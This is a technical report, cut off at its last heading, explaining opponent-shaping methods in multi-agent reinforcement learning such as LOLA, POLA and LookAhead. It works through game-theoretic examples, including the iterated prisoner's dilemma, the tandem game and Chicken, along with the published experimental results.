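# Opponent-shaping learners and whether their goals extend to other agents' learning

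## Learners that treat each other as fixed, and the question that shaping raises

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An opponent-shaping learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the others learn, and steers that learning to its own advantage. "Opponent" is the customary term in the literature, and Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use it for any other agent, even when the game is not one of pure conflict. "Co-player" is a more neutral word for both rivals and partners.

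Most learning agents improve their own results and treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment, without trying to shape how those agents learn. Opponent shaping departs from this default, and both its appeal and the puzzle about its goals start from the problems the default causes.

### Policies, returns and the naive learner

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. A policy may have a handful of parameters in a toy game or billions in a large neural network. A player's return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1. With two players, each player's expected return depends on both sets of parameters. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) denotes player 1's expected return, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters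 of the two players.

The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁ is the direction in which a small change of θ₁ raises V₁ fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in that direction:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, with θ₂ held at its current value. A player that learns by this rule is called a naive learner, and the change the rule makes to its parameters is called its update. Player 2 updates θ₂ by the same rule at the same time, using V₂.

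Each player's gradient would be correct if the other player were fixed, but both are learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that the environment is non-stationary from one player's perspective because part of it is learning. They add that a player's actions contribute to this change, since co-players base their updates on the histories that those actions help to produce. A naive learner therefore influences the learning of others all the time, but its update rule has no term for that influence.

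### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does (0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates, −2 rather than −3 if the other defects). A single round therefore has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In that equilibrium both players defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

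Repetition changes this, because a player's next move can depend on the last round. A policy with a memory of one round needs five numbers: the probability of cooperating at the start, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The order used here is opening, CC, CD, DC, DD, where the first letter of each pair is the player's own move. Always defecting is then (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and afterwards copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round, and two unconditional defectors average −2. Both pairs are Nash equilibria of the repeated game, and there are infinitely many others, so the rules alone do not determine which policies two learners will end up with.

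Naive learners nearly always end up defecting against each other. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs from random starting policies, with exact gradients and a γ of 0.96, and the average reward was −1.98 per round. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues ran the game 300 times in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), starting with cooperation probabilities around one half, and their naive pairs also mostly defected.

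The clearest account of why is in Wolfe and Plotkin's *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026). They consider players who respond only to the co-player's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. One extra unit of cooperation by player 1 then lowers its payoff by c but raises player 2's cooperation by r₂, which returns br₂ to player 1. Player 1's gradient therefore has the factor br₂ − c for both of its probabilities, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r₂ exceeds c/b.

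The payoffs in the table are the case b = 2 and c = 1, less 2 throughout, so the threshold is 1/2. Discounting at 0.96 raises it slightly, to about 0.52. A co-player who cooperates 70% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection returns only 0.6 of a point for each point given up by cooperating. If an untrained co-player is equally likely to have any combination of p and q, its chance of exceeding the threshold is only one in eight. Most naive learners therefore begin by learning to cooperate less, after both cooperation and defection. As both probabilities approach zero, so does the difference between them, and each player's gradient then points clearly towards more defection.

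Selfish learning does not have to end this way. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) concerns learners that estimate the value of each action in each situation and play against copies of themselves. Under certain assumptions, they provably reach a cooperative policy called Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. In the paper's simulations, dropping any one of three assumptions prevented this.

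Wolfe and Plotkin found a different exception, in a population of 2,500 gradient learners who all played each other with c/b at 1/2. When everyone had the same learning rate, the whole population ended in defection. But when learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. The slow learners kept their high reciprocity through the early collapse, and the rest of the population later followed them back to it. An isolated pair did not recover this way, even with random noise added to its learning. In both populations, each learner's objective was its own average payoff. The populations differed in the spread of their learning rates, which is not part of any learner's payoff.

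### A joint process that may minimise nothing

Training a single learner has an aim in a fairly clear sense. Gradient descent lowers the loss, which is the negative of the return, and under mild conditions it settles at a point where the gradient is zero. Do two learners together have an aim in the same sense?

The usual setting for this question is a differentiable game. Each player i controls its own parameters θᵢ and has a smooth loss Lᵢ, which may depend on every player's parameters. The gradients of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters form the vector ξ = (∇₁L₁, …, ∇ₙLₙ). Naive learning with a common learning rate α changes all the parameters at once by −αξ.

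Now let player 1 control a single number x, with loss xy, and let player 2 control y, with loss −xy. Then ξ = (y, −x), and one round of naive learning takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx). With α = 0.1, the pair goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). In that second step player 1's move would have lowered its loss from 0.1 to 0.099 had y stayed put. But y moved too, and the loss nearly doubled, to 0.198. The squared distance from the origin after any step is

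(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²)

so here it grows by 1% each time. The pair circles the origin about once every 63 steps and comes round 37% farther out. The origin is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the players spiral away from it while each of them follows a correct gradient.

Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop the circling. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that in the limit of infinitely small steps, x² + y² stays constant and the pair goes round the same circle forever. This rules out a joint aim in the ordinary sense of a quantity that training steadily lowers. Such a quantity would have to be lower after a full turn, but the parameters would be back where they began, so its value would be the same.

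Calculus can also be used to show that the combined update ξ is not the gradient of any function. If ξ were the gradient of some smooth function f, then ∂f/∂x would be y and ∂f/∂y would be −x. Differentiating the first by y gives 1 and the second by x gives −1, but these mixed derivatives must be equal for a smooth function. In general, ξ is a gradient exactly when its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian of the game, is symmetric. Games with a symmetric Jacobian are called potential games, and in them naive learning is ordinary descent on one function. Most games don't have a symmetric Jacobian, so no single number measures the progress of training in them.

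A function can pass this test without being anybody's goal. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an example. Let a₁ and a₂ be the players' probabilities of cooperating. Player 1's expected payoff is 2a₂ − a₁ − 2, player 2's is 2a₁ − a₂ − 2, and the two add up to a₁ + a₂ − 4. Each player's gradient in its own probability is −1, so the joint update points along (−1, −1), which is the direction of steepest descent on the *sum* of the payoffs. Neither player has the goal of minimizing that sum, but someone who watched only the parameters could reasonably conclude that the system existed to do so. Similarly, the spiral's squared distance from the origin grows at every step, although neither loss rewards distance. The fact that training reliably moves a quantity is therefore only weak evidence about goals.

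*Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) proves a lemma that every continuous dynamical system arises from simultaneous gradient ascent in some game. In general, then, the players' goals do little to constrain the joint process, which can cycle or grow without bound even when every player follows the gradient of its own objective. The paper concludes that a collective of profit-maximisers is not itself rational, because it optimises no shared objective. It cites *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which argued that systems composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function.

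In a note in *Drexler on AI Risk*, a reader asks whether that still holds for agents that use functional decision theory, roughly the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of a procedure that similar agents also run. Such agents might well avoid mutual defection. That would answer Drexler's further point that rational agents can miss outcomes better for all of them, but it would not give a canonical way to add up their utilities. Naive gradient learners don't use functional decision theory in any case.

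Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, shows that no algorithm can restore the missing aim in every game. He constructs a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit far from the origin, and the only point where both gradients vanish is a strict maximum of each player's own loss. An algorithm that avoids such maxima and stops only where the gradients vanish must either diverge to infinite losses or keep moving for ever. Letcher left open whether large practical games behave like this. He also remarks that the goal of an optimisation algorithm is "less clear" in a game than for a single learner, and that people generally settle for reaching a minimum or a Nash equilibrium.

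### Where a shaper's goal might sit

Even a naive learner's goal has to be stated carefully, because the function V₁(θ₁, θ₂) stays the same throughout training but the objective player 1 climbs does not. At each moment player 1 climbs V₁ with θ₂ held at its current value, so its objective changes whenever player 2 learns. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes self-play as working through a sequence of objectives, one for each new version of the opponent. This works well in chess-like games. In games like rock-paper-scissors, the newest version can beat its predecessor but lose to an older one, and general self-play can cycle, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

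Still, on either description the goal is about the player's own return. In this report, a player-level goal is whatever one player's learning or behaviour tends to increase, normally its own return. A goal over the training dynamics would be about how parameters change during training, whether the player's own or someone else's. The two are easy to tell apart with naive learners, because the players have player-level goals while the joint process seems to have no goal, or at most a function that describes its motion and that nobody is trying to minimise.

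Shaping makes this division harder to maintain. In the reactive version of the prisoner's dilemma, player 2's gradient contains the factor 2r₁ − 1, so player 1's reciprocity determines whether player 2 learns to cooperate or to defect. Player 1 gains two points each time player 2 cooperates, but its naive gradient omits its influence on player 2's learning because θ₂ is held fixed. A shaper, by design or because it has learned to, chooses its behaviour partly for the effect on the co-player's future updates. LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, does this by including the co-player's predicted next update in its objective. The outcome can be good for both players, or it can be extortion, where cooperation is the co-player's best reply but the shaper takes the larger share of the gain.

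An opponent-shaping learner still maximises its own return, but its calculation now includes the rule by which another player's parameters change, a part of the process that seemed to have no goal. Meulemans and colleagues describe such a learner's goal as "shaping co-player learning to its own advantage", which can be read in two ways. The learner's only goal may be its own advantage, with shaping as a means, just as a chess player who sacrifices a knight does not have the goal of losing knights. Or the learner may have come to aim at particular changes in the other player's parameters, in which case describing only its return would be incomplete.

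Does a learner that steers another's training have only the goal of doing well in the game, or does it also have a goal about the training itself? The answer matters to anyone building or judging such a learner because it affects whether the learner would stop steering once that no longer improved its own results, and whether it might also try to steer its own future updates.

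## Adding the other player's next update to the objective

In LOLA, Foerster and colleagues wrote the learner's objective by hand to include steering the co-player, so the formula shows which changes in the co-player's learning raise the objective, and why.

### The return after one more update

Where a naive player 1 climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA player climbs

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the update that it predicts player 2 will make next.

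Player 1 has only local information about V₁, namely its value and slopes at the current parameters. Foerster and colleagues therefore replaced the new objective with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation that is good when Δθ₂ is small:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last term multiplies the predicted change in each of player 2's parameters by that parameter's effect on player 1's return, and adds up the products.

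To fill in Δθ₂, LOLA assumes that player 2 is a naive learner with step size η:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

This gradient depends on θ₁, because what pays for player 2 depends on how player 1 behaves. So player 1 can influence the predicted update by changing its own parameters. Differentiating the approximate objective with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

Here ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a table of second derivatives, with a row for each of player 1's parameters and a column for each of player 2's, and ∇₁V₁ is the naive gradient. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) labels the middle term "anticipate" and the last one "shape". Anticipating means adapting to the parameters player 2 is about to have, and shaping means changing what those parameters will be.

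Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipating term. Their reason was that LOLA is about shaping the direction of the co-player's learning, and they left the effect of the missing term to later work. (Letcher and colleagues put it back.) The original LOLA update is therefore

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), a post by the same researchers, explains the new term using two players, Alice and Bob. If Alice is player 1, ∇₂V₁ measures how her return depends on changes in Bob's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how Bob's next learning step depends on her policy. Their product measures how Alice can change Bob's learning step to raise her return.

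In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1's reciprocity determines whether player 2 learns to cooperate. The shaping term therefore pushes player 1 to reciprocate more, even where its naive gradient points towards unconditional defection.

Under LOLA's objective, a change in the co-player's parameters matters only through its effect on player 1's return. The shaping term is a product with ∇₂V₁ as a factor, so if player 2's parameters have no effect on player 1's return, the term is zero, however much player 1 can influence those parameters.

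To steer the other player's update, a learner must differentiate through it as well as predict it. Applying a stop-gradient to Δθ₂, which means treating it as constant when computing the gradient, removes the shaping term and keeps the anticipating one. The result is an older method called LookAhead, whose players mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### A game with two numbers

A small game, invented here purely as an illustration, makes the arithmetic visible. Player 1 sets a number x, player 2 sets a number y, and their returns are

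V₁ = y − x²/2  and  V₂ = xy − y²/2

Player 1 likes y to be high but pays for any x other than zero. Player 2 does best by matching x.

Two naive learners follow the slopes −x and x − y. Both slopes are zero only at x = y = 0, so the learners settle there and each gets a return of 0. Player 1 never learns to raise x above 0, because doing so lowers its own return when y is held fixed.

A LOLA player 1 predicts that player 2 will change y by η(x − y). One more unit of y is worth 1 to player 1, and one more unit of x raises player 2's slope by 1, so the shaping term is η × 1 × 1. The dropped term would be zero here, because x doesn't affect what a unit of y is worth to player 1. Player 1's slope is now −x + η, so it settles at x = η, and a naive player 2 then settles at y = η. With η = 0.1, raising x takes 0.005 from player 1's payoff, but the resulting rise in y leaves player 1 with 0.095 instead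 of 0. Player 2 gains only 0.005.

At this resting point, player 1's naive slope is −0.1. Someone who knew V₁ but nothing about the learning would see player 1 giving up 0.005 again and again for no apparent reason. The loss makes sense only as a way of keeping player 2's learning target higher.

If player 2 stops learning with y stuck at 0.1, player 1's best choice is x = 0, for a return of 0.1. But the LOLA formula still contains the predicted update η(x − y), so player 1 stays at x = 0.1 and keeps trying to steer player 2, even though this now lowers its return. The false prediction, which nothing in the update rule corrects, is enough to explain this behavior without assuming that player 1 values controlling y. A builder who wants the steering to end when it stops being useful has to add a check that the co-player is still learning as predicted.

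Hutter gives the example of a simplified ultimatum game. A proposer divides $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour, and a responder can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept the unequal split more often, since $2 is better than nothing. With an assumed step size of 1, a LOLA responder learns in some situations to accept it *less* often, because frequent rejection gives the proposer a reason to learn to make equal offers.

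### Experiments with LOLA

Foerster and colleagues trained LOLA pairs 50 times in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients and second derivatives. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation and far above the naive pairs' −1.98. The probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81.0% for LOLA players and 20.8% for naive ones. The 20.8% presumably includes players whose policies resembled tit-for-tat but who met defection anyway, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average would have been about −1.8. The returns are therefore the safer measure. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and got similar returns, −1.04 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for naive ones.

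In most applications, a learner can't compute these derivatives exactly and has to estimate them from play. Foerster and colleagues derived an estimator for the shaping term that is correct on average. With batches of 4,000 episodes, LOLA pairs reached −1.17 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 66.4%, while naive pairs stayed at −1.98.

LOLA's results in matching pennies show that it does not aim at cooperation as such. In this zero-sum game, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. LOLA players with exact gradients reached it 98.8% of the time, while naive players never did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA player anticipates that exploiting a co-player's lopsided play would make the LOLA player itself easier to exploit after the co-player's next update.

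The most informative experiment for judging a shaper has different kinds of learner play each other in the prisoner's dilemma. One of them is a second-order LOLA player, which assumes that its co-player is also a LOLA player. Each entry below is the average return of the learner named in the row.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
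| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

A naive learner gets −1.54 against a LOLA player, much better than the −1.99 it gets against another naive learner. The LOLA player gets −1.28. Being shaped benefits the naive learner here, though the LOLA player gains more.

LOLA also has the best result in every column, so whatever the co-player uses, a self-interested player would choose LOLA over naive learning and have no reason to go on to the second order. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that there would be no arms race of ever more elaborate corrections. Against a LOLA co-player, a second-order player models the co-player correctly but earns −1.17, while a LOLA player wrongly treats the co-player as naive and earns −1.04. A more accurate model of the other player's learning therefore does not guarantee a better result. But the test covered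 only local, gradient-based rules in one game. Foerster and colleagues left open whether a broader search could find a way to exploit LOLA, and a later method called M-FOS did.

The Coin Game was meant to show that LOLA works with neural networks. A red and a blue player move around a grid and get one point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. If both players pick up coins of either colour, they average zero points. Over 10 training runs, pairs of naive players took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA players took were their own colour.

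This result is weaker than the others. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, report bugs in the original game code, including one that settled every tie in favour of the red player, and say these make the original results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA players soon learned to always defect. They also used a different estimator, a larger network and shorter episodes, so their finding does not cleanly refute the original result, but the evidence for LOLA now rests mainly on the small matrix games.

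### What a LOLA player has to know

The shaping term contains θ₂, V₂ and η. To compute it, player 1 needs the co-player's parameters and payoffs, and must correctly guess how the co-player learns. A player in a game cannot normally see any of this. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls such access to other agents' parameters implausible when those agents are autonomous.

Foerster and colleagues offered opponent modelling as a substitute for seeing the parameters. Player 1 records what player 2 does in each situation and fits a model policy θ̂₂ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

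θ̂₂ = argmax Σₜ log π(action of player 2 at time t | situation at time t)

It then puts θ̂₂ in place of θ₂ in the update and refits the model as player 2 changes. In the Coin Game, this lowered the share of own-colour coins from about 80% to about 60% and made training less stable. Part of the loss is unavoidable because many different settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same behaviour. For example, renumbering the hidden units changes the parameters but not the actions, so the learner cannot infer the co-player's exact parameters from behaviour alone.

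Opponent modelling works better when a policy consists of only five probabilities. Lee and colleagues entered this version of LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma tournament of nine methods, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round. It came second, with an average of 1.96. Against a naive learner, it scored 2.90 and the learner scored 2.60. The tournament's winner, an update rule found by machine search, scored 3.96 against the same naive learner, which scored 0.90. By that comparison, LOLA shapes its opponent only mildly. It still used both players' payoffs and assumed a naive co-player.

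LOLA players can fail to cooperate if they assume the wrong step size for their co-player. Hutter tested assumed step sizes from a tenth to a hundred times the real one. He used a version of LOLA that kept the anticipating term, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where each player could partly predict the other's choice. When the assumed step was much too small, the players behaved like naive learners and defected. Mutual cooperation was almost certain when the assumed step was about three times the real one. At larger assumed steps, cooperation became less reliable but remained the most common outcome. He found similar results in the iterated game.

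The best assumed step was larger than the real one, which is probably related to LOLA's short foresight. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the method's perspective as myopic. In the two-number game, player 2 eventually matches any x that player 1 holds, so raising x by one unit eventually raises y by one unit. A LOLA player counts only the first step of that adjustment, which is η. Hutter notes that assuming a much larger step amounts to looking several of the co-player's steps ahead. This is a crude substitute, because it extends one linear prediction along a path that may curve.

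Even when a learner has all the information it needs, its estimates of second derivatives from play are noisy. OpenAI says LOLA works best with large batches and complete episodes, which take a lot of memory and computation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) says its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, which would rule out language models. The matrix of second derivatives does have that many entries, but a program can multiply it by ∇₂V₁ without writing it out. Noise and missing information are probably the harder obstacles.

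When two LOLA players meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive, as Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) point out in *COLA*. The results can still be good, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the players can also show what Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour, where each pushes ahead expecting the other to give way.

### Making the update depend on behaviour alone

Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA's update depends on how a policy is represented as numbers, not only on what the policy does. This flaw remains even when player 1 knows everything about player 2.

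The two-number game shows how this can happen. Suppose player 2 stores its number as z, with y = 2z, and takes gradient steps on z. The game is the same, but a change in z moves y twice as far and the slope with respect to z is twice as large, so the predicted change in y becomes 4η(x − y). With η = 0.1, the LOLA player settles at x = 0.4 instead of 0.1 and ends with 0.32 instead of 0.095.

In this example, player 2 learns faster in one version, so player 1 is right to respond to the difference. That justification doesn't apply to opponent modelling, where player 1 sees only y and has to choose whether to model player 2 with y or with z. Player 1's policy then depends on an arbitrary choice of notation.

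Zhao and colleagues showed the same problem in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They gave a single LOLA update to each of two neural networks that had different weights but behaved identically, and the resulting policies were very different. They also rewrote the five-number policy so that one parameter raised cooperation in one situation and lowered it in all the others. The new parameters could still represent every policy, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat.

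Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), changes the penalty implicit in a gradient step. An ordinary gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the squared distance moved in parameter space. Because that distance depends on how the policy is parameterised, POLA instead penalises the change in behaviour, D(π, π′), which measures how far the action probabilities of a new policy π′ differ from those of the old policy π.

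In the ideal version, player 1 chooses its new policy π₁′ to maximise

V₁(π₁′, R(π₁′)) − β₁ D(π₁, π₁′)

where R(π₁′) is player 2's predicted response, the policy π₂′ that maximises

V₂(π₁′, π₂′) − β₂ D(π₂, π₂′)

The weights β₁ and β₂ limit how far each policy moves in one update. As in LOLA, player 1 accounts for the effect of its own choice on player 2's response. But every quantity in the two expressions is now a return or a difference between policies, so two sets of parameters that produce the same behaviour before the update also do so after it. Zhao and colleagues proved this assuming that each maximisation has a single solution. They also showed that POLA reduces to LOLA when both objectives are replaced with linear approximations and both penalties with distances between parameters.

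In the two-number game, let D be the squared change in a player's number and let β₂ be 4.5. Player 2's predicted response is then (x + 9y)/10. Increasing x by 1 therefore raises the predicted y by 0.1, and player 1 settles at x = 0.1 whether player 2 stores y or z.

Solving these problems exactly is usually impossible. Outer POLA approximates the solution by predicting an ordinary gradient step for player 2 and repeatedly improving player 1's policy until it stops changing. Zhao and colleagues compared it with LOLA over 20 runs per setting in a rescaled version of the prisoner's dilemma above, tuning each method for its best results. The entries below are average probabilities of cooperating, with the player's own last move listed first.

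| Method and form of policy | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA, five numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, five numbers rewritten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Outer POLA, five numbers | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, five numbers rewritten | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
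| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

LOLA learned exact tit-for-tat with the plain five-number policy but didn't learn anything close to it with the rewritten one. Outer POLA learned some form of reciprocity in all three cases, but its behavior still depended somewhat on how the policy was represented. With a neural network, it cooperated 45% of the time after the co-player had defected on it, compared with 8% for the plain policy.

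A version of POLA that learns from sampled play did well in harder settings, using recurrent networks that could respond to the whole history of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, POLA players cooperated with each other almost all the time and defected against a program that always defects, while pairs of LOLA players often ended up defecting. POLA players also took more coins of their own colour than LOLA players in the corrected Coin Game. Fitting a model to the co-player's actions instead of reading its parameters made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly reduced cooperation in the Coin Game.

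POLA needs a lot of experience. In these experiments, each POLA update improved player 1's policy 200 times in succession, and each improvement used two simulated steps of the co-player and fresh rounds of play. When experience is scarce, POLA's advantage can disappear. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, which had 50 matches of 20 rounds per pairing, a POLA entrant with a fitted model of its co-player came fifth in the prisoner's dilemma, behind LOLA. Against a copy of itself, it did barely better than two naive learners do against each other.

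Against a naive learner, however, the same POLA player earned 3.75 per round and its co-player earned 1.26, whereas LOLA had earned 2.90 and its co-player 2.60. Differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Still, both methods optimize the same kind of objective, player 1's return after the co-player's next update, and POLA, which was designed to optimize it more faithfully, took far more from a learner that could not shape its learning in return. POLA's cooperative results come from games between two POLA players, and like LOLA's, its objective gives no weight to the co-player's return.

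## Keeping two shapers from harming each other

When two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. This error did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but in some other games it leaves both worse off than two naive learners would be.

### A tandem with riders facing opposite ways

Letcher and colleagues built a small game to show the problem. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways. Player 1 pedals forwards with force x and player 2 with force y, and negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. The tandem moves well only if one of them pedals backwards, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to make as low as possible, are

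L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x  and  L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The slope of each player's loss in its own variable is 2(x + y − 1), so naive learners stop wherever x + y = 1. If they start with x = y, they stop at x = y = 0.5, where both losses are 0. Both would do better at x = y = 0.25, where each loss is −0.25, but neither can lower its own loss by reducing its variable alone.

Suppose both players now use LOLA with the anticipating and the shaping term, starting from x = y = 0.5. Each has a learning rate of α = 0.1 and expects the other to learn at the same rate. If player 1 raises x by one unit, player 2's slope rises by 2, so a naive player 2 would lower y by 0.2. Player 1's loss falls by 2 for each unit that y falls, so pedalling harder seems to reduce it by 0.4 per unit, and player 1 raises x to 0.54. Player 2 makes the same calculation and raises y to 0.54. Neither gives way as the other expected,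 so x + y is now 1.08 and each loss is 0.086. They keep pushing until x + y reaches 4/3, where each has a loss of 0.444.

Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times from random starting points near zero, and the LOLA players' losses averaged 4/9. For a small step size α, the players settle where x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α), which is greater than 1. Smaller steps reduce the harm but also slow learning.

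The same pushing works very well against a naive co-player, for whom LOLA's prediction is correct. With α = 0.1 and only player 1 using LOLA, x + y settles at 1.125, but x rises by 0.025 every round and the naive player gives way by lowering y by the same amount. This continues indefinitely, with player 1's loss falling by 0.05 per round and player 2's rising by 0.05.

The damage can be much greater in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gives each driver 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. Each entry below is the average payoff of the learner named in the row.

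| | Against naive | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.0 | −0.97 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 |

Two LOLA learners crash about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues found that a LOLA learner goes straight with high probability after a single update from most random starting policies, to make the other learner swerve. This works against a naive learner, which loses nearly a full point per game.

The four entries nearly match the payoffs of Chicken itself, with naive learning in place of swerving and LOLA in place of going straight. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA was the best choice whatever the co-player used. In Chicken, LOLA is the better choice only if the co-player doesn't use it, so two people who build learners for this game face the same dilemma as the drivers.

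### Predicting without steering

The simplest repair is to keep the prediction and give up the steering. This is LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010, before LOLA existed. In the notation of Letcher and colleagues, player 1 lowers

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + ⊥Δθ₂)

where ⊥ is the stop-gradient, which holds the predicted update fixed. In code this is a single operation, called stop_gradient in TensorFlow and detach in PyTorch.

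Letcher and colleagues add that LookAhead's assumption is the more accurate one when players update at the same time. Player 2's next step depends on player 1's current parameters, because player 2 cannot yet see the ones player 1 is about to choose. A change in θ₁ can affect player 2's learning only from the following step on.

In the two-number game, where V₁ = y − x²/2, a LookAhead player 1 predicts that y will move by η(x − y) but treats that movement as fixed. Its slope is therefore −x, so it stays at x = 0, like a naive learner. In the tandem game, each LookAhead player's slope is 2(1 − 2α)(x + y − 1), which is zero exactly where the naive slope is, so the players stop at x + y = 1.

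Prediction alone can also stop the outward spiral in the game with losses xy and −xy. With α = 0.1, naive learning increased the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1% per step. LookAhead multiplies the squared distance by 1 − α² + α⁴, or 0.9901, at each step, so the learners spiral inwards.

Letcher and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It concerns stable fixed points, which are settings of all the parameters where every player's own gradient is zero and a second condition also holds. If H is the matrix of derivatives of the players' combined gradient ξ, the second condition is

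uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every direction u

This means that if the players are moved slightly in any direction, their own gradient steps do not, to a first approximation, carry them farther in that direction. The condition is needed because some Nash equilibria are bad places to stop. For example, if one player controls x, the other controls y, and both have the loss xy, the equilibrium at x = y = 0 fails the condition. Neither player can gain by moving alone from there, but both losses fall without limit if one variable rises while the other falls.

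LookAhead provably converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and α is small enough. It also almost never settles at a strict saddle, a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. These results cover any number of players, but they assume that the losses have continuous third derivatives and that H is invertible at the stable fixed point. The tandem game doesn't meet the invertibility assumption, because its fixed points form a line on which H is not invertible. LookAhead does converge on the tandem game, but that follows from the formula for its slope rather than from these results.

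LookAhead players are stable because they have given up shaping, and they pay for it in the prisoner's dilemma, where they mostly defect.

Another way to get stability is to make it part of the objective. An earlier method, consensus optimisation, adds to every player's loss a penalty that grows with the size of all the players' gradients. This rewards each player for bringing training to rest, which is plainly a goal over the training dynamics. *Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) tests the method on a game with losses y² − x² and x² − y², where each player does best by moving its own number as far from zero as possible. Consensus optimisation converged to x = y = 0, the worst choice for both players. The gradients vanish there, so the penalty is zero. LookAhead, which has no such penalty, moved away from zero.

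### Shaping only where it agrees with LookAhead

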